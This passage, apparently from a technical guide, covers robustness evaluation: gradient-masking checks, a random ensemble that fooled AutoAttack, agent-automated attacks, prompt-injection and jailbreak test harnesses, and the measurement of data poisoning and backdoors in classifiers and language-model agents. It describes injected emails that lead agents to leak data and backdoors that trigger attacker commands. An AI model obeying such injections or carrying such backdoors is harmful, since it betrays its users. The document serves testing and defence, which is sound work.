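| Incomplete optimisation | the loss was still improving when the attack stopped | more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | the altered input fools a stand-in model but not the real one | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no budget limit | change the loss |

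Two of these need a formula. For unstable predictions, the script records the loss L₀ at the input and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001. It then computes the average relative difference, up to a maximum of 1:

V = min((1/100) Σ_i |(L₀ − L_i)/L₀|, 1)

The script raises the indicator if V is at least 10%. For example, if the loss is 2.0 at the input and differs from that by 0.5 on average at the nearby points, V is 25%, and a gradient measured at the input is unlikely to be much use.

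For incomplete optimisation, the script tracks the best loss found so far, B, and compares its improvement over the last ten of n steps with its improvement over the whole run:

D = |B_n − B_{n−10}| / (max B − min B)

Suppose the best loss rises from 1 to 4 during an attack, including a rise of 0.2 in the last ten steps. D is then 0.2/3, or 6.7%. This is above the 1% limit, so the attack needs more or larger steps.

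Before attacking, the script checks about ten inputs for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, because either problem would waste the full run. After the attack, it looks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If it finds none of these and the attack still fails, it tries an unlimited attack on a small sample.

Silent success, where an attack finds an input that fools the model but returns one that doesn't, was surprisingly common. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks returned the last input it tried even if an earlier one had worked. A wrapper like AttackBench's avoids the problem.

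The k-winners-take-all model illustrates what the indicators can find. Each layer of this network keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to an image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes erratically and its gradient gives an attack little guidance. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the original PGD test on 100 images, the model kept 67% accuracy. The script found unstable predictions on all ten sampled images, silent success on 23% of the test images and incomplete optimisation on 11%. The unlimited attack failed on four images out of ten.

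Pintor and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points around each image, saved the best result and allowed more steps. Accuracy fell to 9%. The script still found incomplete optimisation on 6% of the images, so the true figure may be below 9%.

Pintor and colleagues corrected the tests of seven defences in total. The original attacks had left between 32% and 95% accuracy, and the corrected ones left between 0% and 9%. This is weaker evidence for the indicators than it seems, because other researchers had already broken most of these defences. Pintor and colleagues also examined six newer defended models, five of which had robust accuracies between 47% and 65%. Attacks with unlimited budgets failed on some of the sampled images for all six, and they called the evaluations unreliable. But they gave no lower scores for these models, so it isn't clear whether the indicator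 had detected hidden weaknesses or just an attack that works badly with unlimited budgets.

The remedies also differ in how easily they can be automated. A script can save the best input or add more steps. Pintor and colleagues say that changing the loss to suit a particular defence, which is often the most important change, is hard to automate.

### An ensemble that fooled AutoAttack

A model has to stop both the gradient attacks and Square Attack to get a high score under AutoAttack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a simple way to do that without making a model much more robust.

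In one experiment, a small denoising network, or front end, was placed before an ordinary classifier. The classifier's weights stayed fixed while the front end was trained on adversarial examples, with very small adjustments and at most one pass through the data. The trained front end returned almost the same image it received. Gradient attacks mostly failed against the combined model, even though every part of it had a gradient and the design included a shortcut connection, which usually helps gradients flow.

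They then built ensembles of three such models. Each ensemble used one of its models, chosen at random, each time it received an image. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 classifiers at a budget of 8/255. Each figure comes from 500 images and has a margin of error of up to 5 percentage points.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | not needed |
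| One classifier with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three classifiers, picked at random | 92% | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Three with front ends, picked at random | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stopped PGD. The random choice of model for each query stopped Square, because it made it hard to determine whether Square's change to the input had moved the scores. The standard version of AutoAttack would have shown that the single model with a front end was not robust, since it includes Square, which reduced that model's accuracy to 1%. But none of AutoAttack's standard attacks worked on the ensemble that combined the front end with random choice.

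The adaptive attack was simple. Boytsov and colleagues ignored the front end when computing gradients, because it barely changes an image. Ten steps of PGD with five restarts were enough.

With the best classifiers they tried, the ensembles scored about as well under AutoAttack as the leading models on RobustBench at the time.

| Dataset | Clean | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack | Best on RobustBench |
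|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 74% | 5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 54% | 3% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 82% | 63% | 0% | 59.6% |

The ensembles' AutoAttack scores have margins of error of 5 to 9 points, so they don't show that the ensembles would have ranked first. RobustBench doesn't accept random models anyway, but someone testing their own model could easily make this mistake. AutoAttack warns users when it detects randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. For random models, AutoAttack recommends a version that averages gradients but leaves out the Square attack. Boytsov and colleagues used that version on the ensembles and added Square.

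In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Boytsov and colleagues used classifiers adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. A random ensemble of three, each with a front end, had 94.4% clean accuracy and 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The AutoAttack figure would have been far above any real result on the leaderboard. In an adaptive attack, they made adversarial examples on the classifiers without their front ends and tested the full ensemble on them, and accuracy fell to 18.2%. The remaining accuracy probably came from the adversarial training, since the ensembles of ordinary classifiers had ended near zero.

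The large-ε and black-box checks would both have raised suspicions about the models with front ends. The models' accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew and was still above zero at ε = 1, and black-box attacks did better than gradient attacks on single models. Gradient attacks did better on ordinary adversarially trained models. One such model kept 53% accuracy when PGD estimated gradients from scores and 42% when it used the real ones.

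AutoAttack can work on random ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues also built three random ensembles from adversarially trained models of different designs, without front ends. AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below their members' average accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack's trouble came from the combination of randomness and masked gradients. Randomness can also enter a test by accident. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random parts of them during training. If a tester forgets to switch a PyTorch model from training to evaluation mode, dropout stays on and the model behaves much like a random ensemble.

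### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied, and someone who understood the defence had to adjust each attack. The front-end models support that conclusion for fixed attack packages, but it may not apply to a language model that can read a defence's code and write its own attack.

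Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure how well such agents do. They searched nearly all the papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years for defences of image classifiers and tried to run the published code. Most of it still didn't work after a few hours of effort. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and they added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent gets the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and has to return altered images. It breaks a defence if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on unaltered ones.

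Their agent worked in four stages, which show where it got stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that round at attacking the real implementations, it completed each stage for this many of the 51:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Get a usable gradient | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

The agents failed most often before the attack began, often because they couldn't convert complicated image processing into a form the attack could use. They broke none of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1 because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Later failures were more like those of human testers. In one case, an agent invented a gradient for a step that had none, but the invented gradient was useless for finding adversarial examples. When gradients were masked, the agents never correctly identified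 a fix.

Scores rose in the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), where Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and an ensemble of agents broke 37%. The ensemble broke 87% of the simplified defences. Agents have become much more capable since then, so these figures probably understate what they could do in late 2026. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have devised attacks on language models that beat earlier automated methods, and argues that evaluations of new defences should include at least this kind of search.

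The benchmark's pass mark takes some care to interpret because it doesn't account for the robustness reported for each defence. A model with 85% clean accuracy and a correctly reported robust accuracy of 40% would count as broken even if an attack only reduced its accuracy to that 40%. Some of the defences also had published attacks that may have been in the language models' training data, although giving an agent the attack paper didn't help much. Square Attack could probably break some of the defences too, and using it requires no understanding of how they work.

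Even so, the results weaken the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Tramèr and colleagues still seem right that each defence needs its own attack, but a person no longer always has to write it. An agent is worth trying for testers because its successes are easy to check. In the first round of the benchmark, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence than a success, especially if the agent never got the code to run.

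### What Auto-ART's experiments show

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a framework that tries to detect gradient masking before running attacks that need a lot of compute. It offers more than 50 attacks and several kinds of compliance report, but its value as a test depends on whether it can detect the masking.

The main signal is the average length (ℓ2 norm) of the loss gradient, and Auto-ART treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of masking. Talluri tested this threshold on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and two exceeded it, with scores of 0.11 and 0.14. These were the two least robust models in the group, with 60.27% and 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Talluri doesn't report a stronger attack that lowers either figure, so there is little reason to think that the two models' gradients were masked. A long gradient means that a small change to the image can raise the loss quickly,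 which is also true of a model that is simply easy to attack.

The signal would also miss one of the best-known kinds of masking. Multiplying the malware detector's weights by 200 makes its gradient zero, so the detector gets the best possible score. Auto-ART has two other signals: the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. Its combined rule requires two of the three signals, so both of these would have to flag the detector.

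Talluri reports that the full screening step detected 11 of 12 setups known to have masked gradients, or 92%. With so few cases, the paper's 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%. Talluri also chose the 0.1 threshold to reach that detection rate on the same 12 setups, so the result doesn't show how well the threshold would work on new ones. A fairer test would set the threshold on one group of models and try it on another, which would include models that adaptive attacks had failed to break, to measure how often it raises false alarms.

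A second measure, based on how far apart a network keeps its classes internally, ranked the ten models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack and took about a thirtieth of the time. This could be useful for sorting drafts of a model. But agreement with AutoAttack doesn't show that the measure would detect a model that AutoAttack wrongly rates as robust, and Talluri also tuned this measure's cut-offs on the same ten models. None of the experiments used an attack built for a particular defence, so they don't show whether Auto-ART would have caught a model like the random ensembles with front ends.

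## Automated attack tests for language models

Testers of image classifiers use a norm to limit how much the attacker may change the input, and a label to check whether the model was wrong. Testers of language models limit other things, such as where the attacker's text may appear, how long it may be and how many times the attacker may try, because a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. They also have no single correct label to check the output against, since many different replies to a prompt are acceptable and many others are harmful. A judge, often a second language model, therefore has to read each reply and decide whether it is acceptable.

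Some replies are hard even for a person to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a user who kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model declined each time, but while declining it described how to put such a list together. This reply would pass if the judge checks for a refusal, but might fail if the judge checks for useful help. The tester has to choose which of these to check for and should publish the judge's instructions.

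### Refusal tests and prompt-injection tests

A refusal test uses a script to send a model harmful requests, as a user might, and counts how often the model declines. Anthropic ran one on Claude as a coding agent, a model that can take actions such as running programs. The test had 61 prompts that break the company's usage policy and 61 that are sensitive but legitimate, and each was run ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others. Both figures are needed because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first. AgentHarm, a public benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), gives an agent malicious tasks with several steps and checks whether it refuses or completes them.

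Running each of the 61 prompts ten times gives 610 results, but they are not independent. If the model responds to a given prompt the same way every time, the test effectively has 61 results and a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the runs were fully independent, the margin would be about 2 points. The previous model, Mythos 5, refused 90.7%, and that difference is noise under either assumption.

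A prompt-injection test checks whether a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. In an example from Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attack succeeds if the agent follows the instructions in an email and discloses private information, and fails if the agent only summarises the email, as the user asked.

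### How the harnesses work

An assessment script for language models, often called a harness, has a test set, an attack generator, a target, a judge and a score. In outline:

```
for scenario in test_set:
    history = []
    for attempt in range(n):
        attack = generator(scenario, history)    # a stored text or a new one
        result = target(scenario, attack)        # the reply and any actions
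        success = judge(scenario, result)
        history.append((attack, result, success))
    save(scenario, history)

report(success_per_attempt, success_per_scenario, n)
```

A generator that ignores the history gives a fixed test. One that uses the history can improve its attack after each failure.

garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, comes with a large stock of attack prompts grouped into "probes". It sends them to the target, runs a detector over the replies and reports a failure rate for each probe. Some detectors just search for particular strings, and others are trained classifiers. It suits a first, broad sweep. PyRIT, from Microsoft, is closer to a construction kit. The tester chooses the objectives, the target and the scorer, and can have an attacker model hold a whole conversation with the target, revising each message in light of the last reply. The scorer is often a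 language model as well.

*AgentDojo* (2024) tests agents against prompt injection in simulated workplaces with email, banking, travel booking and team chat. It began with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Each test case pairs a user's task, such as summarizing unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as getting a copy of the user's calendar. The harness puts the attacker's text where the agent would normally find text written by strangers, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated workplace, for example whether money was transferred. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task directly, as a user request. This shows whether the agent can do the task at all, so that a model unable to make a bank transfer isn't mistaken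 for a secure one.

Testers also need to record how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, because an agent that ignores every email is safe but useless. According to *StepGuard*, the tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, are longer and include helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't do well by disregarding everything it reads.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. In 1,000 attempts with a true success rate of 2%, there are 20 successes and 980 failures. The judge flags 18 of the successes and 49 of the failures, so nearly three-quarters of its 67 flags are false, and the script reports a success rate of 6.7%.

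This matters more as models improve. If a developer halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 5.85%, and a model that never failed would still score 5%. For a weak model with a true rate of 50%, the same judge gives 47.5%. The judge overstates any true rate below one-third and understates any above it, so strong and weak models look closer together than they are. The measured rate is a lower bound for classifiers, but false alarms mean that it isn't one here.

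A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

True rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. The result is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. Assuming 4% would give 3.1%, and assuming 6% would give 0.8%. Estimating that rate to within one percentage point would require about 1,800 hand-labelled failures. When successes are rare, it is much easier to have someone read every reply the judge flagged. In this example, that person would read 67 replies and find 18 real successes, or 1.8%, but would not see the two that the judge missed.

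The error rates may also differ between target models. A model that discusses the subject at length while refusing could easily cause more false alarms than one that declines in a sentence.

AgentDojo's coded checks avoid this problem, which is why many prompt-injection tests use them. But they catch only what the programmer thought of. For example, if a check looks only for an email to the attacker, an agent that leaks the same data through a shared document will pass.

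### Counting repeated attempts

If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A developer could truthfully report either 1% or 63% for the same model, so any reported rate has to include the number of attempts. False alarms accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly marks 5% of failed attacks as successes would report at least one success in 100 attempts 99.4% of the time, even if every attack failed.

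Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. The average is again 1%, but 100 attempts in every scenario would still break only one. In the results Anthropic reports for its models without their extra protection against prompt injection, successful attacks also tend to be concentrated in some scenarios. The third column shows roughly how many scenarios would have been broken if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success.

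| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios expected to fall | Scenarios that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding, 200 attempts each | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 |
| Sonnet 5, coding, 200 attempts each | 0.3% | 18 of 40 | 7 |
| Fable 5, computer use, 200 attempts each | 2.50% | 14 of 14 | 6 |
| Fable 5.1, browser, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 26 of 110 | 10 |

Applying the 63% calculation to the per-attempt rate would have overestimated the damage in every row. Attackers who learn from each failure make an underestimate more likely, because their later attempts are better than their first. Repeating an identical attack may add almost nothing to the chance of success, particularly at "temperature zero", where the model always picks its most likely next word. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used that setting to test 13 models on AgentDojo.

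If a script has many different attacks for each scenario, it can estimate an attacker's chance of success over several attempts without assuming that the attempts are independent. For example, if 1 of 50 attacks works in a scenario, an attacker who picks 15 of the 50 at random will include it 30% of the time. The script calculates this probability for each scenario and averages the results.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If the agent reading each inbox has a 1% chance of obeying the email, ten will obey on average, even if the outcomes are correlated.

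### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks takes little compute to run and is easy to repeat, but it works much like a transfer attack, since people or programs wrote the attacks against other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to help with requests it would otherwise refuse. Attacker models wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. This makes the improvement since then look larger than it would on neutral prompts. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist the attacks in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model kept out of that training. OpenAI also ran attackers that change strategy during a conversation, a test the model passes only if none of n attempts obtains unsafe help.

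Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues, who found that defences which look strong against fixed attacks usually fail against adaptive ones. It also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Google had already adopted a similar approach. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a suite of adaptive attacks that the company runs continuously against versions of its Gemini models.

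Shade itself is only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trains it on 40 coding scenarios against older Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the newest ones. In 2026 the company trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded against models that reason before they answer, again without the extra protection:

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
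|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 did clearly better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but clearly worse in the new test. The earlier attacker was weak, which made Opus 5 look robust, just as gradient masking can make a classifier look robust. The new test is highly permissive, as Anthropic says, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely have either advantage, but the earlier attacker had both, so these advantages don't explain the change in results.

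### Comparing the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. The one for Fable 5.1 contains all of these attack success rates:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, strongest safeguards on | 0% | attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | single attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1.0% | at least one success in 15 attempts |
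| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | 12.80% | attempts |
| Coding, stronger attacker, no probes | 56.87% | attempts |
| Coding, stronger attacker, no probes | 95% | scenarios with a success in 200 attempts |

The probes here are monitors that scan incoming material for injected instructions, and are unrelated to garak's probes. Quoting any one of these figures as the model's attack success rate would be accurate but misleading.

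It also isn't always clear which model a rate describes. When a classifier flags a possible cyber or biology risk, a request to Fable 5.1 is passed to an older model. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, that older model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is therefore a reasonable figure for the product but close to useless for judging the new model. The 369 requests aren't a fair sample either, because they include only those the classifier let through.

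OpenAI instead reports the share of attacks that a model resists. For hidden instructions from its automated attacker, GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that this share rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The share of successful attacks therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the 3.77% figure and cautions that it is a share of attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach. Because OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, a high score on GPT-Red's attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than the same score against an attacker Astra had not trained against.

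The closest thing to a shared test is Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from its public competitions, where people try to hijack AI agents. Both companies published results on it in the first days of September 2026.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the benchmark | 1,804 | 1,810 |
| At least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Protection during the test | general blocking classifiers, none specific to prompt injection | "safeguards-enabled" version |

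Fable 5.1 was probably the harder of the two to hijack on this benchmark, because six extra attacks can't account for much of this gap and Fable 5.1 ran without the protection designed for these attacks. The size of the gap is less certain. Older models answered 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, and its 1.0% comes from only five successes in 7,124 runs, so a repeat could easily produce two or ten. The benchmark also tends to favour models that contestants didn't attack in the competitions, because people tailored the attacks to the models they faced. Anthropic leaves the attacked models out of its comparison for that reason.

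A figure for Google on the same scale comes from its competitor Anthropic, which lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2% over 15 attempts, the best result among other developers' models in its chart. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The difference between 9.2% and Astra's 8.5% is too small to rank the two.

Comparing one company's cards over time is not much more reliable. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, injected instructions hijacked Anthropic's browser agent in 31.5% of attempts with Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The September figure for Fable 5.1 was 2.64%, but the number of test environments had fallen from 129 to 110, so part of the drop may come from the change in the test. OpenAI dropped its older prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Gray Swan also found that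 some runs in earlier Anthropic cards were wrongly labeled as tests without reasoning, because a changed default setting had switched reasoning on. A script that sets every option explicitly would have prevented this error.

New cards come out every few months. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists prompt injection among the subjects of its card. Benchmarks change almost as fast. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor presents a set of attacks on office tasks with coded checks, and claims that it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model would have received a perfect score on any other known benchmark.

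## Measuring sensitivity to poisoned training data

To measure how sensitive a training procedure is to poisoned data, the tester trains some models on clean data and others on data with planted examples, then compares the models. The measurements to compare depend on the kind of poisoning.

### Kinds of poisoning and how to score them

Label flipping makes a model worse in general, so the drop in accuracy on clean test data measures the damage. Khan and Abusaqer picked the examples to flip at random and gave each one a random wrong label. This is a mild test, because an attacker who chose the examples carefully could probably do more harm with the same number.

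Tests for a backdoor need to measure both accuracy on clean inputs, which should hardly change if the backdoor is well hidden, and the attack success rate (ASR) on inputs that contain the trigger.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker slightly alters some of the training inputs so that the model learns a false pattern from them, but leaves every label correct. Some clean-label attacks plant a backdoor. Others are triggerless, meaning they make the model misclassify one particular input, such as a photograph, without changing that input.

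Triggerless attacks take far more computing time to evaluate because each poisoned model yields only one success or failure, whereas a single backdoored model yields an ASR over thousands of triggered inputs. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore ran 100 trials for most of their figures, each with a new training run and a randomly chosen target. The standard error of a success rate p over N trials is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a rate of 50% over 100 trials, that is 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points. The papers that introduced two of these attacks had used 30 and 50 trials.

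The poison rate also needs a stated denominator. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) defines the rate for clean-label attacks as a percentage of the target class only. In a dataset with ten equal classes, poisoning 10% of the target class poisons 1% of all the data. One clean-label attack in the paper had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 1.78% with 10% of the target class poisoned. A reader who thought 10% of the whole dataset was poisoned would think the attack even weaker than it was.

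### The retraining procedure

For a backdoor, the script looks roughly like this:

```
for seed in seeds:
    clean = train(data, settings, seed)
    record(0, seed, accuracy(clean, test),
           target_rate(clean, triggered_test))

    for count in poison_counts:
        poisoned = add_poison(copy(data), count, seed)
        model = train(poisoned, settings, seed)
        record(count, seed, accuracy(model, test),
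               target_rate(model, triggered_test))
```

The seed determines the model's initial weights, the order of the training examples and which examples the script poisons. The triggered test set is a copy of the ordinary one with the trigger added and the target class left out. For label flipping, the script needs only the ordinary test set.

The test must use the team's usual training settings, including the optimiser, data augmentation and stopping rule, and these must be the same for the clean and poisoned runs. If the team retunes the settings for each poisoned run, it can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of the tuning.

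The tester has to choose whether poisoned examples replace clean ones or are added to them. Replacement keeps the dataset the same size, while addition is closer to what happens when a stranger posts reviews. The choice hardly matters when there are few poisoned examples, but the tester should record it.

The trigger should be added to the raw data, before any preprocessing. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *BackFed* that most of the attack code they examined added the trigger after steps such as normalisation, which rescales the pixel values. A real attacker can't do that, because the victim's software does the rescaling. In one published attack, the poisoned inputs could take values outside the range of real images. When Dao and colleagues corrected this, the attack became much less effective.

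With five seeds and six poison counts, the script trains 35 models. This takes little compute for a small classifier but is infeasible for a large language model.

### What the clean model already does

The script also runs the clean models on the triggered test set, because a trigger can change a model's output without any poisoning. For example, a sticker on a stop sign may hide part of the word, and a model trained without stickered images may then sometimes classify the sign as "speed limit". If "speed limit" is the target, those errors would count towards the ASR.

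*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* shows how large this baseline can be. The 2026 paper tests whether posts planted in public discussions can make a language model prefer one of two named entities. With poison in 0.001% of the training text, the smallest model preferred the attacker's choice 58.3% of the time. A clean model of the same size preferred it 55.3% of the time, so the poison added 3.0 percentage points. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it added 18.6 percentage points.

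The tester can also calculate what share of the clean model's non-target answers the poison changed to the target answer. If the clean model gives the target answer at rate c and the poisoned model at rate p, the share is (p − c)/(1 − c), assuming the poisoned model still gives the target answer wherever the clean model did. Here that is 3.0/44.7, or about 7%.

Tests of a poisoned model should also include requests without the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026), which studies how to detect poisoned language models, tried to plant a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests. In models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 72% to 82% of requests with the trigger and 23% to 45% without it, so the trigger explains only part of the higher rate. Such a model is dangerous even when nobody uses the trigger, and an ordinary refusal test would probably catch it.

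### A small example with handwritten digits

Khan and Abusaqer's experiment with handwritten digits is small enough to go through in more detail. These are their results for two of the three classifiers, each trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000 others:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.05% | 94.75% |
| 400 labels flipped (5%) | 87.65% | 94.20% |
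| 800 labels flipped (10%) | 85.90% | 94.40% |
| 1,600 labels flipped (20%) | 83.00% | 94.00% |
| Backdoor in 400 images (5%) | 90.10% | 94.80% |
| ASR of that backdoor | 98.56% | 100% |

Flipping labels clearly harms logistic regression, and the harm grows with the number of flips. The random forest seems almost unaffected. Its largest loss in accuracy, 0.75 percentage points, is 15 of the 2,000 test images. This loss may not be real, since the margin of error at an accuracy of about 94% is roughly 1 point. Because the forests trained on clean and flipped labels were tested on the same images, a tester could get a more precise answer by comparing their results image by image. A net loss of 15 images would be strong evidence of harm if one forest was right and the other wrong on only 20 images, but weak evidence if this happened on 200.

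There are other signs of noise. The random forest did better with 800 flipped labels than with 400. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, its accuracy rose from 83.85% with 400 flipped labels to 84.35% with 1,600. With a single seed, differences of this size may be chance.

The ranking of the three models reverses under the backdoor attack. The random forest resisted flipped labels best, but it learned the backdoor perfectly, and its accuracy was slightly higher than the clean model's. A team that tested only label flipping would have picked it as the safest of the three.

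The 100% attack success rate (ASR) is less informative than it looks. The trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner, which is almost always black in images of handwritten digits, so the clean data contains almost no conflicting examples. A subtler trigger might need many more poisoned images. The experiment also starts at 400 poisoned images, and the ASR never fell below 96.67% across both datasets and all three classifiers, so the point where the attack begins to fail must lie below 400. A better sweep would have halved the count each time, to 200, 100, 50 and so on, until the backdoor stopped working.

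Khan and Abusaqer don't report how often their clean models classify a digit with the trigger as a zero. The rate is probably low, since pixels that are nearly always black do little to help a clean model tell digits apart. The rate is harder to guess on Fashion-MNIST, where bags and coats fill more of the frame.

### Variation between seeds

Sometimes a single seed would have been enough. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained an image classifier with four additional seeds for each of several backdoors. For three standard attacks, clean accuracy and ASR each varied by less than half a percentage point across seeds.

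Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite. They trained language models from scratch on text with 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They gave each agent 32 tries at every triggered prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any try produced the command. These are the results for their more effective trigger, with three seeds for each size:

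| Parameters | Average ASR | Lowest seed | Highest seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% | 30.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% | 83.5% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% | 96.7% |

Someone who trained the middle model only once could have reported 24% or 84%. The two studies probably differ because of saturation. With 5% poison, an easy trigger installs every time, so the seed has little effect. When a backdoor only just installs, small random differences in training have a large effect.

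This suggests spending most of the runs near that point. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an agent call software tools without the user's knowledge, did this with 161 training runs. It used four seeds for each combination of settings in the region where the backdoor began to appear.

Results should be reported separately for each run because an average can hide differences between them. An average ASR of 50% could mean that every model responds to the trigger half the time, or that half the models always respond and the rest never do. These are different risks for a team that will train and release only one model. *SilentCall* reports a pattern closer to the second case, in which the number of poisoned examples determined whether a run acquired the backdoor, but not how strong the backdoor was once acquired.

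Training with three random seeds, a common choice, gives little evidence about how often a backdoor installs. If a backdoor installs in only 37% of training runs, it will still install in all three about 5% of the time. A backdoor that installs in 63% of runs will also fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. For ten failures in a row to be that unlikely, the backdoor only has to install in 26% of runs.

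### How the training setup changes the result

This table shows other changes, besides data augmentation, that Schwarzschild and colleagues made when they re-created published attacks. The success rates come from the paper's appendix. Feature collision and convex polytope are triggerless attacks, and the last column shows a backdoor attack whose poisoned images keep their correct labels.

| Change to the original test | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor |
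|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Usual optimiser, normalisation and augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already used) | 80% |
| Changes to each image limited to 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% |
| Victim pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% |

(For convex polytope with the usual training, the main text of the paper gives 19% instead of 12%.)

The fourth row concerns whether these attacks were clean-label. Under the original papers' looser limits, some of the poisoned images were so distorted that a person checking the data would have noticed them. One image of a cat no longer showed any recognisable object.

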